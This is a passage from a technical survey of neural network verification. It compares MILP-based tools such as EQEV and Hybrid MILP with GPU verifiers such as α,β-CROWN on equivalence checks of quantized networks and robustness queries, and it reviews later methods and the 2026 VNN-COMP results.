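For global δ-equivalence, Huang and colleagues ran one query for each combination of network and δ, over a region that includes every possible image. They added much larger values of δ. The table gives each query's answer and running time in seconds.

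| δ | FC1-100 | FC2-100 | CNN1 | CNN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | SAT, 90 | SAT, 1,540 | SAT, 222 | SAT, 409 |
| 1.9 | SAT, 117 | unknown | SAT, 219 | SAT, 426 |
| 2.1 | SAT, 131 | unknown | SAT, 578 | SAT, 360 |
| 2.3 | SAT, 159 | unknown | SAT, 254 | unknown |
| 5 | SAT, 146 | unknown | SAT, 199 | SAT, 493 |
| 15 | SAT, 117 | unknown | SAT, 162 | SAT, 796 |
| 20 | SAT, 165 | unknown | SAT, 127 | SAT, 508 |

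EQEV found counterexamples for 21 queries, timed out on the other seven and did not prove any network globally equivalent. For three of the networks, at least one image makes a score differ by at least 20. The running times for FC1-100 and CNN1 do not clearly rise with δ, so the largest differences may be well above 20.

Huang and colleagues attribute these differences to how PyTorch chooses the scales and zero points. PyTorch sets them using training images, so the integers cover the range of values that real digits produce. An image that looks like noise can push a neuron's value far outside this range, and clipping then cuts off most of it.

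They conclude that quantization in the main deep learning frameworks keeps the networks equivalent near real data but not elsewhere. For the networks they tested, there is good evidence that equivalence fails away from real data. The evidence for equivalence near real data depends on the network and on δ. The proofs for FC1-100 and CNN1 at δ = 3 support it, but only for changes of up to four grey levels. For FC2-100, more than 90 of the 100 images remained undecided at δ = 2.3 for every radius.

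The results for CNN2 also show that solving times are erratic. EQEV found a counterexample for δ = 5 in 493 seconds but timed out after 1,800 seconds for δ = 2.3. Any input on which the scores differ by at least 5 also makes them differ by at least 2.3, so the second query had at least as many solutions as the first. The solver searched in an order that didn't reach one in time, even with hundreds of CPUs and several configurations. CNN2 also took longer than CNN1 for six of the seven values of δ, although it has half as many filters.

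Reusing counterexamples would have avoided this time-out. For each of the three networks with an answer at δ = 20, the counterexample found there is also valid for every smaller δ. Starting with the largest δ and moving to a smaller one only after a time-out or a proof would have been enough.

The local results may also resolve some of the unknown results for FC2-100, because a counterexample near one image is also a global counterexample if its pixels stay between 0 and 255. At radius 12, EQEV solved 48 local queries for δ = 1.9 and 12 for δ = 2.1. If the estimate above is right, it found counterexamples in at least 45 of the queries for δ = 1.9 and 9 of those for δ = 2.1. In that case, FC2-100 is not globally equivalent for either value, even though the global queries ran out of time.

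### Work since 2024

EQEV's code is public, but no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment, extended the tool or used it as a baseline. Teuber and colleagues published VeryDiff, an equivalence verifier, a few months after the EQEV paper. They compared it with the equivalence tools NNEquiv, MILPEquiv and NeuroDiff and with the general verifier α,β-CROWN, but not with EQEV, and they left out the quantized networks that had been used to evaluate NeuroDiff. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a theoretical paper on quantized networks, cites work from 2021 when it discusses how to check two networks for equivalence.

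*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) describes CoMPAQt, the closest later system. CoMPAQt also uses a MILP containing both the quantized and the original network and covers every possible input, but it concerns the label rather than the difference in scores. For each label, it computes a bound on how far the quantized network's highest score can lead the second-highest while the original network assigns a different label. If the lead on a new image is larger than this bound, the two networks must agree on the label. Otherwise, the image goes to a version of the network with more bits and, if necessary, to the original.

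This gives a useful global guarantee where a yes-or-no query about the scores would only return a counterexample. Its usefulness depends on the number of bits. On an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound for the 8-bit version averaged 1.85, and only 14% of the test images had a larger lead. For the 12-bit version, the bound was 0.16, and 91% of the images had a larger lead. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran Gurobi on 32 cores for up to 1.5 hours per program, which is at most 48 CPU-hours and less than a third of the CPU time of an EQEV run that times out. However, CoMPAQt's networks are smaller, and it replaces the individual integer values of a neuron with a relaxation, so its bounds may be higher than the true values.

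CoMPAQt also makes better use of runs that time out. A solver that maximises a quantity keeps an upper bound on it and lowers that bound during the search, so a run that stops early still gives a valid bound. EQEV could do the same by using the optimisation form of its query. It could then report, for example, that the difference is certainly below 2.6 instead of returning "unknown" for δ = 2.3.

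Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested the components of their system separately, on a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons that predicts whether credit card clients will default. The plain program with both networks gave an average bound of 3.38 for the 8-bit version and 5.54 for the 16-bit version. When they added constraints that tie each quantized neuron to its original counterpart, as QEBVerif does, the bounds fell to 1.36 and 0.23, with the same number of cores and no more time. This result comes from only one network, but EQEV's program contains no such constraints, and adding them might help with its hardest queries more than adding CPUs would.

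## Are many CPUs better spent on tighter bounds, or replaced by GPUs?

A cluster can also compute tighter bounds for different neurons in parallel before the search begins. These bounds determine how many binary variables a MILP needs and how loose its relaxation is. GPU verifiers use rougher bounds, but compute them for thousands of branches at once.

### One small MILP per neuron

A MILP solver can find exact bounds on a neuron's input by maximising and minimising it subject to the constraints for all the earlier layers. For a neuron deep in the network, however, each of these programs is nearly as hard to solve as the original query.

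*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* keeps these programs small by including only the last few layers up to the neuron being bounded, called the horizon. With a horizon of two, the program for a neuron in layer 4 starts from the outputs of layer 2 and uses the bounds already computed for them. Leaving out earlier constraints can only loosen the new bounds, so they remain sound.

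The method works through the network one layer at a time and handles all the neurons in a layer in parallel, using MPI between machines and threads within them. In the experiments, each layer had 256 neurons with two threads per neuron, so it used 512 threads. Each MILP could run for 30 seconds, so a layer took at most a minute. A MILP that stops early still gives a valid, slightly looser bound, whereas in EQEV one slow sub-problem delays the whole proof.

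The solver can also stop as soon as it has determined the neuron's state. If it proves that the neuron's input is never positive, the neuron is always inactive and the solver doesn't need to find the exact maximum.

The table shows results for 85 robustness queries on MNIST networks with an average of 756 ReLUs. Each row corresponds to a different method of computing the bounds, after which Gurobi receives the query. The two steps share a 20-minute limit. CROWN and α-CROWN are fast methods used by GPU verifiers. Solved queries include proofs and counterexamples.

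| Method for the bounds | Unstable neurons | Queries solved | Seconds for bounds | Seconds for final MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 37 | 4 | 709 |
| CROWN | 302 | 62 | 4 | 346 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 61 | 5 | 341 |
| MILPs with all earlier layers | 102 | 79 | 121 | 81 |
| MILPs with a rolling horizon | 102 | 80 | 90 | 65 |

Compared with α-CROWN, the rolling horizon took 85 seconds longer to compute the bounds but saved 276 seconds in the final search. It did slightly better than the programs that included all earlier layers, which would give tighter bounds with unlimited time. This is probably because larger programs reach the 30-second limit more often.

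Within five minutes, the method settled one query that no complete verifier in the VNN-COMP competition had solved. The horizon length was crucial for this query. A horizon of two stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a horizon of three stabilised almost as many as a horizon that included every earlier layer.

These are wall-clock times, and the tighter bounds took far more hardware. Ninety seconds on 512 threads is about 13 thread-hours per query, while CROWN needed a GPU for a few seconds. The paper doesn't test whether Gurobi could have caught up if given CROWN's bounds and the same CPU time. It probably couldn't have, because parallel MILP solvers gain little from hundreds of CPUs.

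### Binary variables for only a few neurons

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) also computes each neuron's bounds with small MILPs, but it keeps all the earlier layers and makes the MILPs easier by giving binary variables to only a few ReLUs. The other unstable ReLUs keep the triangle relaxation. With K binary variables, the solver has to consider at most 2^K cases, however large the network is.

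The method solves the fully relaxed program once, then checks how far each ReLU's output in that solution is from its true value. For example, the earlier neuron with bounds of −2 and 3 can output 1.2 in the relaxation when its input is 0. If the solver is maximising a neuron that receives this output with a weight of 0.5, the false output adds 0.6 to the result. A binary variable could remove this error.

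If the weight were −0.5, the solver would choose the lowest output the relaxation allows. That output is 0, the true value, so a binary variable would not improve the bound. A 2020 method that used only the size of the weight and the width of the bounds would give the two cases the same score. Liao and colleagues prove that their score never underestimates how much one binary variable can improve the bound.

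They tested the scores on a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs. For one image and one layer, four binary variables chosen by the new score gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by the 2020 method. They base their claim of about six times fewer binary variables on this result, and they report similar patterns for other images.

The verifier Hybrid MILP first runs the GPU verifier α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. It then uses the small MILPs, on 20 CPU threads, for the images that remain undecided. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that each tool proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. An image is "possibly robust" if the network classifies it correctly and no attack found a counterexample.

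| Network | ReLUs | Possibly robust | α,β-CROWN, 2,000-second limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 90 | 40 (1,026 s) | 77 (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 96 | 50 (930 s) | 88 (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 86 | 28 (1,163 s) | 71 (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 91 | 37 (1,083 s) | 83 (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 94 | 44 (1,002 s) | 84 (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN | 16,634 | 62 | 42 (373 s) | 51 (417 s) |

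More time hardly helps α,β-CROWN on these networks. On the smallest one, raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the number of proofs from 33 to 40. The number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to time, but a proof can require exponentially many.

Solving the full MILP does not help much either, as it also verified 40 images on the smallest network with a limit of 10,000 seconds. Hybrid MILP's programs are less exact than the full one, so the improvement comes from tightening the bounds layer by layer.

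An older variant of α,β-CROWN combined the two approaches by using full MILPs to tighten the bounds of early neurons. On the smallest network, it verified 77 images, as many as Hybrid MILP, but took twice as long. It verified 65 and 75 images on the two eight-layer networks and could not handle the two largest networks.

Liao and colleagues chose these six networks because branch and bound struggles with them. They also included a much larger network, with 107,496 ReLUs, that was trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every image on that network in about two seconds, though the network classified only 29% of the images correctly. Hybrid MILP can't settle every query, because most ReLUs stay relaxed. It left 8 to 15 images undecided on each of the six hard networks.

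### Branch and bound on a GPU

A GPU has thousands of small processors that work best when they all perform the same operation on different numbers. Linear programming solvers are a poor fit for GPUs because each step depends on the previous one and different branches need different steps. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well.

CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y = αx, with α between 0 and 1. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs that is never greater than the true output. The minimum of this function is easy to find because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

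For example, suppose x lies between −2 and 3, y = max(0, x), and the output f = y − 0.5x must never be negative. Replacing y with αx gives f ≥ (α − 0.5)x. The lower bound is −1.5 with α = 0 and −1 with α = 1, so neither proves the property. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0, which proves it. α-CROWN searches for good values of α with gradient steps, much like those used to train a network.

If the bound is still too low, α,β-CROWN splits on a neuron's state. In the branch where the neuron is active, x must be at least 0. The verifier uses this condition by subtracting βx from the output f, for some β ≥ 0, because a hidden neuron's x depends on many inputs and the condition can't be reduced to a shorter range for one of them. Since x ≥ 0 in this branch, subtracting βx never increases the output, so any lower bound on f − βx is also a lower bound on f. In the example, f = 0.5x in the active branch,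 and its minimum over the whole range from −2 to 3 is −1. With β = 0.5, f − βx is always 0, which proves the branch.

Every allowed choice of α and β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop improving them as soon as the bound reaches zero, without finding the best values.

All the branches of a query use the same network weights and differ only in their neuron bounds and fixed states, so a GPU can process them in large batches. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, α,β-CROWN processed 49,888 sub-problems in ten rounds with a batch size of 4,096. EQEV runs about 300 processes at most, though each is a full MILP search. The GPU's bounds for a single branch are usually weaker. Before any splitting, α-CROWN can at best match the triangle relaxation, so the verifier needs more branches or extra cutting planes to compensate.

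### Merging many checks into one query

EQEV's property partitioning splits one query with many alternatives into many queries. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) instead combine many queries into one with many alternatives in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*. They study neural networks that choose how much electricity each generator should produce, and check whether the networks' choices ever break a limit.

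They merge the checks by adding layers that compute the smallest safety margin. For two margins p and q, one ReLU is enough:

min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q).

The smaller of two margins p and q is p − ReLU(p − q). If p = 5 and q = 2, this gives 5 − 3 = 2. The added layers compare margins in pairs, then compare the results, until only the smallest margin remains. If it is never negative, no limit is ever broken. Each comparison uses one ReLU and removes one margin, so 68 limits need 67 extra ReLUs.

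The "or" may still require splitting, because each new ReLU may be unstable. But the query now has one network and one output, which is the form α,β-CROWN accepts, and the GPU can work on all the limits together.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with Gurobi 10.0 on a network with 1,000 ReLUs for a standard model of a power grid with 300 connection points. They let each load vary by up to 25% in either direction and checked 68 generator limits at five settings, from 80% to 120% of the limits' normal values. At the four lower settings, a limit could be broken. α,β-CROWN took about 6 seconds to find this each time, and Gurobi took 35 to 43 seconds. At 120%, α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds to prove that all the limits hold, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

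The claimed speed-up of more than 100 times is based on that last query. The comparison also combines several differences, since α,β-CROWN used a powerful A100 GPU and a specialised algorithm. Checking the 68 limits separately with α,β-CROWN would have shown how much the merging helped, but the paper doesn't include this test.

Merging was meant to allow thousands of power lines to be checked at once, but the experiments do not check that many. Line flows must also satisfy physical equations, such as power balance at every connection point. A MILP can include each of these equations as a linear constraint, but α,β-CROWN had no way to include them. Chevalier and colleagues worked out how to add such constraints with multipliers similar to β. They tested the method on a grid with four connection points and a network with four ReLUs, and only for the first relaxation, without branching.

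### Spreading a verifier over several GPUs

Memory often limits GPU verifiers. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone, and the verifier must also store the coefficients of its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split this data between two GPUs by adapting two methods used to train large models.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of a weight matrix and does part of the calculation. This reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB for a network with one very wide hidden layer. But verifying deeper networks also requires bounds for neurons inside the divided layers. Computing these with CROWN would require a lot of communication between GPUs, so the implementation uses interval arithmetic. The bounds stay sound but become much looser. On MNIST networks, the output bounds were practically unchanged for the shallowest model, up to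 5.6 wider on one side for a deeper one, and up to 792 wider for the deepest.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. The GPUs assemble each full weight matrix just before using it, then discard it. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are identical to those from one GPU. On wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% when the verifier computed bounds without branching.

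Using more than one GPU saved little or no memory per GPU when the verifier also used branch and bound, because α,β-CROWN stores separate slopes for the neurons in every sub-problem. For one MNIST network, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB and the weights only 1.5 MB, and each of the two GPUs needed slightly more memory than one GPU working alone. On a medium-sized network for colour images, peak memory per GPU fell by about 3%.

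These experiments used only two GPUs and were meant to save memory. They did not make verification faster. To speed it up, the GPUs would have to work on different parts of the search, as the machines in EQEV do. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest, as future work, splitting the input region between GPUs.

### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP lets each team choose between cloud machines that cost the same. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues offered 64 virtual CPUs without a GPU, 32 with an A10G GPU, or 8 with an older V100. Every team that used a GPU chose the A10G. Eleven teams took part that year, some with two tools, up from eight in the edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe.

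α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The three tools that ran without a GPU came 9th, 11th and 12th. This is weak evidence against CPUs, because none of the three is a strong MILP-based verifier. The tool in 9th place was a deliberately simple baseline that never branches, and the one in 12th place searches for counterexamples and can't give sound proofs.

No leading tool relies on MILP alone, but several use it for part of the verification. α,β-CROWN combines tight bounds with a MILP for smaller networks, and Vibecheck also includes MILP solving. Bright, which came 7th, can send some sub-problems to a MILP solver. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi only for linear programs.

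The networks had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters, and some queries had more than a million inputs. By comparison, EQEV's largest fully connected network has about 89,000 weights. Most time limits were short. The 3,618 queries had a combined limit of 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes each. On a machine with 32 CPUs, that average is 1.3 CPU-hours, while an EQEV query that times out uses 168.

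The ranking therefore mainly shows which tools can solve many queries quickly. Liao and colleagues argue that earlier editions focused on rather easy queries and that developers optimised their tools for those queries. A tool that takes half an hour to solve a hard query would gain little under these rules.

### Fast bounds on quantization error

For quantized networks, some ways of getting better bounds also take less computation. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) represents the possible values of each neuron as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms that each vary between −1 and 1. For example, 10 + 2a − b describes values from 7 to 13. Neurons can share noise terms, so the analysis can track how their values rise and fall together. Weighted sums of zonotopes can be computed exactly.

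Rounding and clipping are not linear, so the method approximates them. If a value's range stays within the clipping limits, the method represents the rounded value as the original plus a new noise term of at most 0.5. If the range crosses a limit, it uses the narrowest sloping strip that contains all the possible outputs. Handling both operations in one step needs only one new noise term and gives tighter bounds than handling them separately.

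A second version, the constrained zonotope, adds limits such as "the output is at least 0" and solves two linear programs for each output. Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with the symbolic form of QEBVerif's difference analysis, without its MILP stage, on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table shows the average width of the error bounds, so smaller values are better. A radius of 3 means each input can change by up to 3/256.

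| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |
| **Average time** | **2 ms** | **382 ms** | **564 ms** |

Constrained zonotopes gave tighter bounds at radii 3 and 6, and QEBVerif gave tighter ones at larger radii. The plain version of the zonotope method was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif. The zonotopes' advantage at small radii also depends on the number of bits, since QEBVerif was slightly better at radius 6 with 10 bits. All the regions surrounded the same input point, so the radius at which QEBVerif overtakes the zonotopes may differ for other inputs.

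At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although a 10-bit network should be much closer to the original. Most of the width must therefore come from the analysis. The method analyses the two networks separately and subtracts the results. QEBVerif does not, and its bounds did become tighter with more bits.

A sound but incomplete bound of this kind leaves a query undecided whenever it reaches δ without proving a violation. The analysis passes through the network only once, so giving it more time does not help.

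The problem is worst when δ is close to the largest actual difference. If that difference is 1.95 and δ = 2, a bound that is 3% too high exceeds δ and cannot prove the property. A definite answer then requires finding a counterexample by another method or splitting the problem, which leads back to branch and bound.

### Where exact MILP still has a case

For a large ReLU network and a standard robustness property, a GPU verifier is the better first choice. If the verifier fails on a small or medium-sized network, running it longer is unlikely to help much, but solving small MILPs on CPUs has often worked in such cases.

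The case for exact MILP is stronger when the query contains something that GPU verifiers do not support well, such as equations that link several outputs or perhaps the rounding in quantized networks. A MILP can express both directly. None of the GPU experiments above compares a quantized network with its original, so it is unknown whether batches of rough bounds would beat EQEV on its own queries. GPU methods would have to branch on rounded values as well as ReLU states, or find another way to limit the rounding errors.

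Even for these queries, a cluster could probably do better by tightening the bounds before it splits the problem. EQEV currently uses only interval analysis for this. On its network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the second layers of the original and quantized networks have 200 neurons in total, so tightening both bounds of each neuron would take 400 small MILPs. With 30 seconds for each MILP and 336 CPUs, this would take about one of the 30 minutes available. Another 200 MILPs could bound the difference between each quantized neuron in that layer and its original. Every sub-problem could use the resulting constraints, which are of the kind that made CoMPAQt's bounds much tighter.
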